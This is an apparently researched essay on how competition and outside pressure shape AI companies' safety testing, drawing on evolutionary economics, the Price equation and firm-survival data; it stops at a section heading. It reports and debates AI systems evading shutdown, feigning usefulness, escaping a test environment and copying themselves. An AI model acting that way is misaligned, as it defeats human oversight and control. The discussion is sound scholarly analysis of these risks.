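# Competitive Pressure, Corporate Incentives and the Development of AI

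## What is claimed about competition and corporate behaviour

Competitive pressure is the loss of customers, money, staff or position that a firm expects if it falls behind a rival. It often benefits the public through lower prices and better products. In artificial intelligence (AI), it also raises a safety concern, because testing a new model for dangerous faults takes time, and a company that tests for longer than its rivals may lose ground to them. Researchers, campaigners and the companies' own staff disagree about how much this pressure determines what AI companies do, and how much laws, lawsuits, protests and customers can counter it.

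The argument is mostly about a few frontier developers, companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of general capability. *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (Connor Martin, 2026) puts four American companies at the top: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google (through its Google DeepMind laboratory) and xAI, now part of SpaceX. Meta, the owner of Facebook, also competes with them, as do Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, which publish models that anyone can download. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reported in July that China's downloadable models were closing the gap.

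### Two claims

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, makes one of the strongest versions of the first claim, that rivalry leaves firms little choice because the careful ones lose. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he starts from ordinary business decisions. A company hands work to AI systems because they are cheaper than people. After months without a fault, managers drop the checks. Some companies give their systems looser instructions than others do, and a system told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told not to break it. Companies that refuse to do the same lose business to those that do. Hendrycks argues that a few conscientious developers cannot prevent this, since "others will build less altruistic agents who will outcompete the altruistic ones." He does not think the outcome is fixed. The paper considers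 several countermeasures, including careful design of the systems' motives, limits on what they may do, and institutions that encourage cooperation. He adds that unprecedented global and economic coordination could prevent the competitive struggle itself.

His conclusion is about the character of future AI systems. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) applies the same reasoning to the companies themselves. According to the paper, many of their employees sincerely care about safety, but a firm that acts on that concern risks going out of business. Its evidence includes three industrial disasters. Ford learned that the fuel tank of its Pinto could explode in a crash, priced the repair at $11 a car and sold the car without it. Boeing rushed out the 737 Max to keep up with Airbus, and two crashes killed 346 people. At Bhopal in India, a Union Carbide subsidiary neglected maintenance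 and training as profits fell, and a gas leak killed thousands. These cases show that commercial pressure can lead to deaths. They are weak evidence of how often it does, because a list of disasters leaves out the firms that faced the same pressure and still paid for safety. Bhopal also fits the argument less well, since a plant can lose money for reasons other than competition.

People inside the industry make a milder version of this claim about their own companies. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Fortune, 2026). They asked the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if that becomes necessary. They wrote that each company is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For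 Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, 2026). The signatories know the industry from within, but they also have a reason to believe this claim, because it excuses their employers for not slowing down alone.

The second claim is that people other than rivals drive much of what firms do. They do this through outside pressure, meaning demands from regulators, courts, activists, customers, investors, or employees acting together. Tyler Johnston, in *Being mindful of the incentives created by pressure campaigns*, describes how activists draw public attention to a company's conduct, and how the threat to its reputation changes what is in the company's interest. He points to animal advocacy as a field where such campaigns have succeeded.

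Perhaps the best argument for this second view comes from medicines. Drug companies gain a great deal by reaching the market first, yet they do not race each other to the bottom on safety. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) think this is most likely because regulation, the industry's own rules, liability and the market together make a drug company bear more of the cost of its failures. Companies still hurry, but outsiders have raised the minimum standard of safety they must meet.

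Askell and her colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, did not expect the same protection to work as well for AI. Buyers can hardly judge how safe an AI system is, and its developer and regulators may not know either. Much of the harm would fall on people who never bought the product, and a large enough disaster would cost more than the company could pay in damages. So the paper supports the second claim for established industries, and something close to the first for AI as it stood in 2019. Lawmakers could in principle fix several of the weaknesses it lists.

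### Three ways competition can change what firms do

Larch, an invented company, has just finished a new model. Its engineers want two more months of testing, but a rival is about to release a similar model, and Larch's managers expect to lose $30 million in contracts if they wait. The tests would cut the chance of a serious failure from 10% to 5%. A failure would cost Larch $400 million in refunds, damages and lost business, so the tests are worth 5% of that, or $20 million, to the company. Because this is less than the expected loss in contracts, Larch skips the tests. Suppose a failure would also do $600 million of harm to people who cannot claim compensation. The tests would then be worth $50 million to Larch and those people combined, but Larch would still skip them because its own benefit would still be $20 million.

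That is a deliberate response to incentives. Larch might instead have reached the same point by imitation, without doing any arithmetic. Its managers might have seen that the best-known company in the field releases its models without the extra two months, assumed that the company knows what it is doing, and done the same. Deliberate responses and imitation are both forms of adaptation, which means any change inside a firm that stays in business, whatever caused it.

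Alternatively, Larch never changes. Its founders insist on the two months every time, the contracts go to other firms, investors lose patience, and after some years Larch is small or has closed. This process is called selection. A population of firms changes because some grow, shrink or close, without any firm changing how it behaves.

Market-wide figures alone cannot show which of the three processes has occurred. Suppose ten companies have equal sales and five of them run the extra tests, so that half of all models sold have had them. Three years later the share is a fifth. Three of the five may have calculated that the tests were not worth running and dropped them, or the same three may have dropped them to copy the market leader. Or all five may have kept testing while their combined sales fell from half the market to a fifth.

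Anyone who wants companies to restore the longer tests needs to know why they shortened them. Companies that weigh costs and returns will respond to a change in either, such as higher damages or a buyer who pays extra for a well-tested model. They will also respond to an agreement under which no rival gains by going first. Askell and colleagues point out that firms can agree not to compete on safety and still compete on everything else. Companies that copy others may need only a better example. If the market leader adopts the longer tests, or someone publishes what its short ones missed, the others may follow with no change in the law. Neither persuasion nor a good example helps a company whose caution is driving it out of business, since its managers already agree. It needs a way to survive, such as a government that buys only well-tested models or a rule that keeps other models off the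 market.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007) that selection has rather little effect among real companies. He grants that incompetent companies go bankrupt, but says that a new company inherits little from an older one and that people design most of what is complicated about any firm. He bases this argument on the Price equation, which splits the change in a population's average trait into a part due to selection and a part due to change within its members. In *The Selfish Machine*, a reply to Hendrycks, Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich add that companies borrow ideas from their competitors, which makes the lines of descent that selection depends on less distinct.

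One of Hendrycks's own examples partly supports them. Microsoft's Internet Explorer, once the dominant web browser, lost its users to better products such as Google's Chrome. Selection acted on the product rather than the company. Microsoft survived and adapted by copying, releasing a new browser, Edge, built on the same underlying technology as Chrome.

None of this refutes the first claim. A firm that never goes bankrupt can still cut its testing because it fears losing contracts, as Larch did. If Yudkowsky is right, the comparison with living things is poor, but the pressure on managers may still be as strong as Hendrycks supposes.

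### Where the claims overlap

Competitive pressure and outside pressure are hard to separate in practice because customers often exert both. A buyer who leaves Larch for a cheaper rival is part of ordinary competition. If the same buyer joins a thousand others who refuse to buy until Larch tests properly, that is a campaign, but Larch loses the same revenue from that buyer either way. Campaigns of the kind Johnston describes work largely through the market, by making some conduct more expensive.

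Laws also work partly through the market. If a court or legislature doubled Larch's cost of a failure to $800 million, the tests would be worth $40 million to the company, and it would run them regardless of contracts. A law requiring every company to run the tests would work differently. Larch would have less to lose by waiting, because its rival would have to wait too. The law could also change which firms survive, since a company that could not afford testing might close.

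Competition (antitrust) law, which exists to stop rivals from making deals at the public's expense, adds to the pressure. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that fear of this law may deter AI companies from testing safety jointly and sharing information, even where the benefit is clear. By contrast, in a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the frontier developers to limit their competition by agreeing among themselves on a pace of development.

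Neither competition nor outside pressure always pushes companies in the same direction. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which calls for a slowdown, that his company set out to make safety something AI companies compete on, a "race to the top". This could work where buyers can see which product is safer and care about the difference, but buyers' ignorance is the first weakness that Askell and colleagues list. Outsiders sometimes want speed. Martin describes the stock market's likely reaction as a strong incentive against slowing down, and Axios reports that American policymakers fear losing the lead to China. Johnston worries that even a campaign for caution can fail, because companies will find it easier to improve their image than their conduct.

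Competitive pressure also varies in strength. People often speak of an AI race, in which developers gain by being first or ahead and may save time by taking less care. Being first is not always an advantage, because, as Askell and colleagues note, a company that enters a market later can build on the leader's research and knows more about what customers want and what regulators will allow. They describe their own analysis as a pessimistic one that covers the case where being first brings at least a moderate advantage. The gap between competitors also matters, because a leader far ahead has less reason to trade safety for speed than one with a close rival.

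Both forces act on every large company, so it is more useful to ask how strong each one is, and which way it pushes, than to ask which claim is true. Larch would have needed another $10 million of incentive to run its tests. A campaign that threatened it with $5 million of lost sales would not have changed its decision, but one that threatened $15 million would have. If the contracts at stake were worth $3 billion, neither campaign would have made a difference. Some people expect the rewards in AI to be far larger than that, which is the main reason for doubting that methods that worked on other industries will work on this one.

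Several kinds of evidence bear on those amounts. Evolutionary theory can show whether selection could make a trait such as haste accumulate over generations of firms, given how poorly firms pass on their habits. Researchers can use records of company openings, growth and closures to separate change due to turnover from change within surviving firms, though the records seldom show why a survivor changed. Mathematical models of a race show what developers acting strategically would do under stated assumptions, and which of those assumptions the result depends on. In laboratory experiments, researchers can vary competition while keeping everything else the same, usually with small sums of money at stake.

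Researchers can study how competition affects safety in other industries by comparing places where a market opened to new rivals with places where it stayed closed. They can study a new regulation or a boycott in much the same way, but it is difficult to apply findings about airlines or hospitals to AI. Scorecards, surveys and testimony from AI companies can show how the companies differ and what their staff believe is driving them, though the staff may be wrong. Individual decisions, such as keeping or dropping a promise or delaying or bringing forward a release, bear most directly on the question, but researchers cannot observe what the company would have done without the rival.

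## Does market competition work like natural selection?

Economists compared markets with natural selection long before anyone applied the comparison to AI. They wanted to explain why firms often seem well suited to their markets even though their managers know little about the future. They argued that unsuitable firms disappear. If that is right, competition could also leave an industry spending little on safety, whatever the firms' founders intended.

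### Survival without foresight

The economist Armen Alchian, in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), began with a problem in the usual assumption that firms maximise profit. A manager choosing between two plans is choosing between two ranges of possible results. One plan may have both a higher average return and a greater chance of ruin, and no calculation shows which plan "maximises" profit. A firm needs only some profit to survive, however it is made. Whether it makes any depends on how it compares with its actual rivals, which Alchian likened to a race where "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf."

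He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they had picked at random, only one of which had petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road would still be moving, and an observer might credit them with foresight. If someone then moved the petrol stations to another road, the travellers stranded there would set off again, and the pattern of traffic would shift even though no traveller had switched roads.

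In his business example, wages rise and every employer tells an interviewer that he has not changed the size of his workforce. Firms that already used less labour per unit of machinery now have lower costs than the others, so more of them survive, and the average firm ends up using less labour through selection, without any firm adapting. The example also shows a limit of interviews as evidence, since managers at AI companies could truthfully say that rivals had never made them cut their testing while the share of well-tested models fell.

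Alchian warned against inferring skill from survival. He borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians toss coins in pairs, once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops as soon as both players have won the same number of tosses. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. Similarly, a firm that has lasted a century may have had good managers, or so many firms may have started that a few lasted that long by chance.

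He started with random choice, but real managers copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, partly because a mistake is harder to excuse when it breaks with custom. In his analogy, imitation corresponds to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profits to natural selection. Some innovations happen by accident, when a firm copies a rival badly and the error turns out to be profitable.

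Milton Friedman used the same mechanism to defend a bolder claim in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953). He argued that firms behave as if they had calculated the most profitable course, because those that stray far from it lose money and close. He compared them to an expert billiards player who hasn't worked out the geometry but makes shots as if he had. Manne and Zywicki (2014), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, read Alchian similarly, as saying that markets "adopt" the firms that fit, so economists can model firms as if they were rational.

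Alchian himself was more cautious. He thought an economist might be "pushing his luck too far" in expecting firms to converge on the best possible action, because the market can select only from actions that someone has tried. If Friedman is right, a firm that spends more on safety than it gets back is making a mistake that the market will eventually remove. On Alchian's account, the same firm can last indefinitely as long as it makes some profit, perhaps because its product is better or its rivals waste money on something else.

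### Where the analogy breaks down

The economist Edith Penrose attacked the whole comparison in *Biological Analogies in the Theory of the Firm* (1952). She argued that animals compete without any plan, because they produce more young than can survive, whereas new firms enter a market because people hope to make money there. The competition that selects among firms therefore depends on the motives that Alchian had set aside.

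She added that people with motives can try to change their surroundings instead of adapting to them. A company facing a costly safety rule can comply or lobby for its repeal. A company that wants to be careful can ask for a law that binds its rivals as well. Alchian replied in 1953 that he had used the biology only to explain his argument, which stood without it. His reply answers the charge of bad biology, but markets still differ from nature because firms can change the conditions that determine whether they survive.

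In *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964), Sidney Winter treated Friedman's claim as something to prove and looked for the conditions it would need. A firm that does well this year must do much the same next year, or its success will not make its behaviour more common. In Alchian's example, the travellers stay on the roads they first chose. If they each picked a new road every morning, an economist could not use the location of the petrol to predict the next day's traffic.

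For selection to work, profitable firms must also grow. An owner who takes the profits out and stays small does not displace competitors, however good his methods are. When profitable firms do grow, they change prices for everyone, and the habit that was most profitable at the old prices may not be the most profitable at the new ones. Winter therefore thought that selection could favour profit-maximising behaviour in some circumstances, but that economists could not take this for granted. The same conditions apply to haste. If a company tests carefully under one chief executive and hurriedly under the next, selection can do little to favour either habit.

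### What firms pass on

Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter proposed in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982) that a firm's behaviour persists through its routines, the regular ways in which it hires people, sets prices, tests products and decides what to research. Routines last because each employee knows their own part, and because starting afresh every time would be slow and would reopen old quarrels. As profitable firms expand, their routines govern more of the industry.

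Firms in this theory also change themselves. When profits fall too low, managers search for better routines, often by studying what other firms do. Nelson and Winter called their theory Lamarckian, after the French naturalist who believed that organisms pass on traits they acquire during life. Copying a routine is difficult because much of it exists only in the practice of the people who carry it out. Even a company opening a second factory may fail to reproduce the routines of the first, and a rival has much less information to work from.

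The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman doubted that organisations could change themselves very much. In *The Population Ecology of Organizations* (1977) they listed obstacles including money sunk in plant and specialised staff, internal politics, precedent, and the loss of legitimacy that may follow a break with the past. The stronger these obstacles are, the more an industry has to change through old organisations dying and new ones being founded.

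Hannan and Freeman went further in *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984), arguing that selection itself produces some of this rigidity. Customers, investors and courts prefer organisations that perform reliably and can account for their actions. Both qualities require procedures that people repeat from day to day, and such procedures are hard to alter. Hannan and Freeman thought that an organisation's goals, lines of authority, basic technology and choice of market form a core that is harder to change than its other features. An organisation that tries to change its core runs a higher risk of failure for some time afterwards, much as a new organisation does.

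Safety spending could be either peripheral or core to a company. A manager can shorten a testing schedule in an afternoon, which suggests that firms would usually adapt to competition before it drove them out of business. But at a company whose founders, staff and customers joined because it promised caution, the same cut might disrupt something core. Theory alone cannot settle whether adaptation or selection matters more, but records of how firms grow and fail can show which has had more effect in other industries.

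### The Price equation

In the early 1970s George Price, an American scientist working in London on the evolution of altruism, published the equation on which Yudkowsky later based his argument about companies. Let z be the trait of interest, such as the percentage of its budget that a firm spends on safety. Let w be the factor by which the firm grows, and let Δz be any change in the firm's own spending. A bar over a letter means the average across firms at the start. Then

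Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Cov(w, z) is the covariance of growth and spending, which is negative when firms that spend more tend to grow less. E is the average of the expression in brackets. The covariance term is the change due to selection, and the E term is the change within firms. The equation doesn't depend on biology. After a round of growth, average spending, weighted by firm size, is E(w(z + Δz))/w̄. Subtracting the old average leaves the two terms shown.

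Take four invented firms of equal size.

| Firm | Spending on safety | Growth factor | Size afterwards, from 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 1.4 | 140 |
| B | 10% | 1.2 | 120 |
| C | 15% | 1.0 | 100 |
| D | 20% | 0.8 | 80 |

The firms spend 12.5% on average, and their average growth factor is 1.1. Multiplying each firm's spending by its growth factor and averaging the results also gives 12.5. Subtracting 1.1 × 12.5 from that figure gives a covariance of −1.25. Dividing the covariance by 1.1 gives a change of −1.14 percentage points, so average spending falls to about 11.4% although no firm has changed its policy.

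Suppose a new rule makes every firm spend two percentage points more and doesn't change how fast any of them grows. The equation's within-firm term is then +2, and the selection term is still −1.14, so together they raise the average to about 13.4%. The careful firms are still shrinking relative to the careless ones, but someone who saw only the higher average might conclude that competition was harmless.

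Imitation can outweigh both effects. If B, C and D had all copied A, the average would have dropped by 7.5 points to 5%. Selection would still account for only 1.1 points of the fall, and imitation for the other 6.4. So imitation appears in the equation as change within firms, whereas Alchian treated it as the counterpart of heredity.

The equation describes a change without identifying its cause. Firm A might have grown because it spent little on safety, or because it had the best product and would have grown at any level of safety spending. The covariance would be −1.25 in both cases, but a firm would gain customers by cutting its safety budget only in the first.

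### Whether corporations evolve

In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, Yudkowsky argues that selection among corporations cannot add up to much change. He quotes the covariance part of Price's equation and asks how much change it could produce over time. In his example, a gene that gives its carriers a 3% advantage takes about 768 generations to spread through a population, and only then can another gene arise that depends on it. These changes can accumulate because DNA copies itself with roughly one error per hundred million letters per generation. He estimates that corporations have had ten generations at most.

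Companies also pass on their traits poorly. Much of a company's character comes from a few senior people, who cannot be copied into a subsidiary when the company spins one off. If a company's descendants hardly resemble it after four generations, selection from before then leaves no trace. Yudkowsky compares bankrupt companies to stars that burn out early. We are more likely to see long-lived stars, but they do not pass their longevity on to new stars.

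He also compares how much information people and selection contribute to a firm. A designer can supply a new feature that would take a thousand yes-or-no choices to specify, while the firm's survival or bankruptcy adds the equivalent of only a few more. If half of all firms fail, a firm's survival adds the equivalent of exactly one choice.

This argument is convincing about where complicated things come from. Selection is unlikely to have assembled a company's accounting system or its method of training an AI model. But a habit of spending less on safety is much simpler. A reader commenting on *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* made the general point with the example of tiny self-copying machines that carry a shut-off switch. If one is built without a working switch, that single change can let its descendants overrun the rest, without anything new or complex having to evolve.

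The four firms behave in the same way. Their average spending falls by 1.1 points in one round, although there are no spin-offs and the only inheritance is that each firm keeps its own policy. If the same growth rates continued, the average would be about 8.0% after five rounds and 6.2% after ten. It would never fall below 5%, because selection can only favour policies that some firm already has. To go lower, a firm would have to try something like 4%, which a manager could decide to do to save money, without any selection.

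Heredity between firms is also stronger than the example of the chief executive suggests. Routines remain after the people who set them up have left, and employees who leave to found a company take their methods with them. Software, manuals and contracts pass from one firm to another as exact copies. But this argument is stronger for technical skill than for attitudes to risk. People often leave a company because they disagree with how it is run, so a new firm may resemble its parent in engineering but take the opposite attitude to risk.

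Yudkowsky points out that the covariance in the equation depends on relative growth, so a gene that saved an entire species from extinction would not become more common, since every member would benefit equally. Similarly, a company whose caution spares its whole industry a disaster gains no advantage over its rivals, because they benefit as much as it does while it bears the expense.

He also points out that selection weakens as members of a population become more alike. If the four firms had spent 11, 12, 13 and 14%, with growth tied to spending as before, one round of selection would have lowered the average only from 12.5% to 12.45%. So besides raising spending directly, a legal minimum can also protect careful firms by limiting how much faster the lowest spenders grow.

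### Selection among AI systems

Hendrycks's main claim avoids Yudkowsky's objection because it is about AI systems, not the companies that build them. Software can be copied almost perfectly, and a developer can produce a new version far faster than a founder can build a new firm. Hendrycks relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: members of a population must differ, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. AI systems already meet all three, because companies build many different models, reuse designs and data from old ones, and drop those that few people want.

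He expects this process to favour some unpleasant traits. A system that its owners find awkward to switch off will tend to outlast one they can remove easily, and a system that only appears useful may win as many users as one that really is. He argues that competition has already eroded safety, citing the move from older programs such as Deep Blue, IBM's 1997 chess champion, to neural networks that learn for themselves. Engineers could inspect the rules Deep Blue followed, while neural networks do more but are much harder to understand. The example shows developers giving up a useful safety property for better performance, but it is not evidence that the newer systems are selfish.

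Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. The conditions can be met even when people control the selection. Dog breeding meets them, and breeders who killed or sterilised aggressive animals produced many meek and obedient dogs. According to Boudry and Friederich, Hendrycks defines natural selection broadly enough to include breeding, then draws conclusions that hold only when nobody is in charge. GPT-5 exists because people at OpenAI decided to build and release it, not because GPT-4 made slightly altered copies of itself that were left to compete.

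Hendrycks considered the possibility that an AI system might behave well only to get through selection. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system with that plan must already be selfish, so the plan cannot explain where the selfishness came from. For deception to evolve in Darwin's sense, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last without developers noticing and selecting against it. They know of no good reason to expect this, though they leave open the possibility that AI systems might become deceptive in some other way.

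"Domesticated" here means only that people control reproduction. Breeders deliberately made some dogs vicious, and an army could choose the AI systems that kill most effectively. The character of the systems therefore depends on what people select for, which competition influences. If customers pay more for a system that works without supervision, developers will select for that even if many of them are uneasy about it. The comparison with breeding is a good answer to the prediction that AI systems will acquire an animal's drive to survive, but a much weaker one to Hendrycks's other worry, that companies will hand over control because their rivals have.

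In April 2026 two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher returned to the question in *Evolvable AI*. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in an open environment. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry welcomed this as close to his own distinction between domestic and feral, but he disagrees with them about how safe breeder scenarios are.

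Farmers bred cattle and sheep for traits that did not help the animals escape, but AI developers select for intelligence, which might help AI escape human control, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Imperfect control makes matters worse because it favours whatever gets round it, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) add that people can judge complex systems only by their outward behaviour, and that tests of this behaviour may miss a rare but catastrophic fault.

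Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that breeders worked from outward traits for thousands of years, knowing nothing of genetics. They did get good results this way, but they also made mistakes. His paper with Friederich mentions potato varieties that turned out to be poisonous. The harm from a bad potato is limited to the people who eat it, so breeders could learn from such errors. Müller and his co-authors doubt that AI developers can do the same.

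There is less disagreement about systems that reproduce without supervision. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, and Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting. A reader commenting on Boudry's essay objected that the line had already blurred, because agents running on OpenAI's models had escaped an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That was a serious loss of control, but evolution would also require copies that differ and pass on their differences. Regulators would need a way to tell when a system had reached that stage. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest formally assessing how far a system and its surroundings have become capable of evolving.

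### A market in machines that copy themselves

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) asks whether market prices could keep such systems in check. In its model, firms run machines on electricity, and each machine's software divides its output between consumer goods and copies of itself. Every machine wears out after one round, so an efficient machine replaces itself with one copy and uses the rest of its output for consumer goods. If each machine receives enough electricity to produce three units, an efficient machine makes one copy and two units of goods, while a rogue machine, the result of a small copying error, might make 1.1 copies and 1.9 units of goods.

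If buyers can see exactly what software each machine runs, prices can keep a rogue machine from spreading faster than the rest. Buyers pay nothing for its copies, and the firm that owns it cannot profitably run it at full power. If buyers cannot tell the machines apart, the rogue's copies sell for the same price and receive the same electricity as any others. Rogues that start as one in a thousand machines would then make up half of all machines after about 73 generations. The only stable outcome in that case is that machines produce only more machines, leaving people with nothing to consume.

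In the case in between, buyers get an imperfect reading of how many copies a machine has made. Ely and Szentes prove the surprising result that the efficient outcome is still unstable, however accurate the reading is, as long as it is not perfect, because small deviations are very hard to catch. Suppose a reading can be wrong by up to 0.1 in either direction, with errors becoming steadily rarer towards that limit. An efficient machine's reading never exceeds 1.1, so buyers scrap all the copies made by any machine with a higher reading.

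A rogue that makes 1.05 copies exceeds the limit of 1.1 in one case out of eight, so on average about 0.92 of its copies survive and its line dies out. A rogue that makes 1.01 copies exceeds the limit once in 200 cases, so on average about 1.005 copies survive and its line grows. In the paper's notation, a rogue that makes h copies leaves at least h × G(1 + a − h) survivors, where a is the largest possible error and G(x) is the probability that the error is no larger than x. This lower bound equals 1 when h is 1, and rises above 1 when h is very slightly larger because the extra copies outweigh the risk of detection.

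That last step works only if very large errors are vanishingly rare. If every error up to 0.1 were equally likely, the rogue that makes 1.01 copies would go over the limit one time in 20, leaving about 0.96 survivors, and the proof would fail. Ely and Szentes exclude this case by assuming that the probabilities change smoothly. The proof depends on this assumption, which is reasonable for most kinds of measurement.

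The theorem also gives no timescale. In the example, a rogue line that gains half a percent per generation needs about 1,400 generations to grow a thousandfold. If readings were ten times as accurate and buyers equally strict, the fastest-growing rogue line would need roughly 140,000 generations. In the model, better monitoring could greatly delay the loss of the efficient outcome but cannot prevent it.

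The damage in this economy comes from buyers' inability to see exactly what they are buying. No firm cuts corners to beat a rival, and nobody is in a race. People in the model also have unusually little power. They control the electricity but cannot rewrite the software, and each machine loads its own code onto every machine it makes. Ely and Szentes cite the use of AI to train new AI as a present-day example of such copying, but it fits only in part, because a developer that finds a fault in an AI model can retrain it or start again from an earlier version.

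## What records show about the survival of firms and other organisations

Economists have followed thousands of firms and factories through official surveys and company accounts to see which ones grow and which close. These records can show how much an industry changes because some firms displace others, and what the successful firms have in common. They cover sales, staff and output but almost never safety, so any conclusion about caution has to be inferred and is less certain.

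### What markets select for

Economists usually judge how good a firm is at its business by its productivity, the amount it produces from given inputs. They often use total factor productivity, which divides output by a weighted combination of labour, machinery and materials. *What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson, 2010), a review of this research, reports large differences within narrow industries. In the average American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes 1.92 times as much from the same measured inputs as a plant at the 10th. The review also cites a study of China and India that found average ratios of more than five to one.

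These gaps persist but shrink over time. About 60% to 80% of a plant's lead or shortfall remains a year later. If the gap kept shrinking at that rate, between 8% and 33% of it would remain after five years.

More productive firms are also more likely to survive, and Syverson calls this finding almost independent of country, period and industry. So selection on efficiency is real, but a plant can stay in business even when a competitor gets 92% more output from the same inputs. In the invented industry that illustrated the Price equation, the most careful firm spent 20% of its budget on safety and the least careful spent 5%, which left the least careful firm about 19% more to spend on everything else. If firms can survive a 92% gap in productivity, many should be able to survive this much smaller disadvantage.

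That comparison has limits. Total factor productivity is the output that measured inputs don't explain, so part of the gap between plants comes from data errors and differences in quality and price. Some of the least productive plants will also soon close. And a safety test may delay a company by months rather than add to its spending, which a productivity figure would not capture.

Most records contain a plant's revenue but not the number of units it sold, so a plant that charges high prices looks efficient. For example, two concrete plants might each spend $90,000 on inputs. The first makes 1,000 loads and sells them at $100 each, for $100,000. The second makes 900 loads and sells them at $120 each, for $108,000, perhaps because its nearest rival is an hour's drive away. The second plant is worse at making concrete, but it earns a profit of $18,000, compared with $10,000 for the first,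 and is more likely to still be operating in ten years.

In *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* (2008), Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson studied industries where they could observe prices and quantities separately. Physically more efficient plants tended to charge less, while plants with high revenue relative to their inputs tended to charge more. Earlier studies had therefore mixed together the opposing effects of efficiency and demand on survival, and had understated both.

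This fits Alchian's view that a firm can survive on any profit, whatever its source. Even a careless company can last if its customers have no other supplier.

### Do better firms grow faster?

Survival alone changes an industry slowly. One of Winter's conditions for selection was that profitable firms must also expand. Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues tested whether they do in *Corporate performances and market selection*, using records of French manufacturers from 1989 to 2004 and Italian ones from 1991 to 2004, all with at least 20 employees. The more efficient firms earned higher profits year after year, but efficiency and profit were both weak predictors of sales growth. Many firms seem to have behaved like the owner in Winter's argument who takes the profits out and stays small.

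Researchers can also measure selection by splitting the change in an industry's productivity into a part within firms and a part between them. Let s be a firm's share of the industry's workers and π its output per worker. A bar means the average of two successive years and Δ the change from one to the next. The change in the industry's productivity, Π, is then

ΔΠ = Σ s̄Δπ + Σ Δs π̄

where Σ means adding up over all firms that were present in both years. The first sum is the within-firm part, which comes from firms becoming more or less productive. The second is the between-firm part, which comes from workers moving towards better or worse firms. This is close to the Price equation, with slightly different weights.

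Suppose two firms each employ half of an industry's workers. One produces 100 units per worker and the other 60, so the average is 80. A year later each firm produces ten more units per worker, and the more productive firm's share of the workforce has risen to 52%. The average is now 90.8. Ten units of the increase came from improvements within the firms, and the remaining 0.8, about 7% of the total, came from the shift of workers to the more productive firm.

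Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, analysed about 36,000 manufacturers in four countries, mostly for the years 2000 to 2007. In the median industry, the movement of workers towards more productive firms accounted for 10% of productivity growth in France, 9% in the United States and 6% in Britain. In Germany the figure was −1%, because workers had moved slightly towards less productive firms. There was no sign of stronger selection in Britain and the United States, despite their freer markets. No industry stood out consistently across countries either. In textiles, for example, the figure was 57% in France and negative in the other three countries.

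The within-firm part covers every kind of adaptation, including changes that competition forced managers to make. So a small between-firm part is evidence of weak selection, but not of weak competitive pressure.

Dosi and colleagues also could not count new firms or closures, because their data did not distinguish closed firms from those with missing accounts. They therefore left out what may be the harshest stage of selection, since about half of all new firms close within five years in the countries with suitable records.

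Productivity accounted for between 14% and 19% of the variation in firms' sales growth in the median industry, depending on the country, compared with 3% to 5% in the earlier Franco-Italian study. Almost all of this came from changes in productivity. Firms grew faster when their productivity was rising, but being more productive than other firms was hardly associated with faster growth.

To explain this, Dosi and colleagues suggest that one industry contains several separate markets. A Fiat 500 does not compete with a Ferrari, so the difference in productivity between the two makers does little to predict which will win customers. Either company can still gain customers by improving. Part of the link between productivity and sales growth may come from sales raising productivity, because a firm that lands a large order without hiring anyone records a rise in both sales and output per worker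 that year. That would make selection look stronger than it is.

If spending on safety works in the same way, a company that shortens its tests might grow faster for a year or two and then gain no further advantage. Selection would then have little effect, because it depends on advantages that last.

A weak statistical link can still matter if it lasts long enough. Suppose better firms grow five percentage points a year faster than average, while luck and other factors give growth rates a standard deviation of 40 points, about the figure for British manufacturers. The advantage then explains less than 2% of the variation in growth. Over ten years, however, it would make a better firm about 63% larger than an average firm that had not grown. If 30% of the advantage fades each year, as may well happen with productivity, the total lead is only about 17 points. A settled attitude to risk might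 last longer than a lead in productivity. If so, selection on caution could eventually outweigh selection on efficiency, even if its effect in any one year were smaller.

### Where replacement matters more

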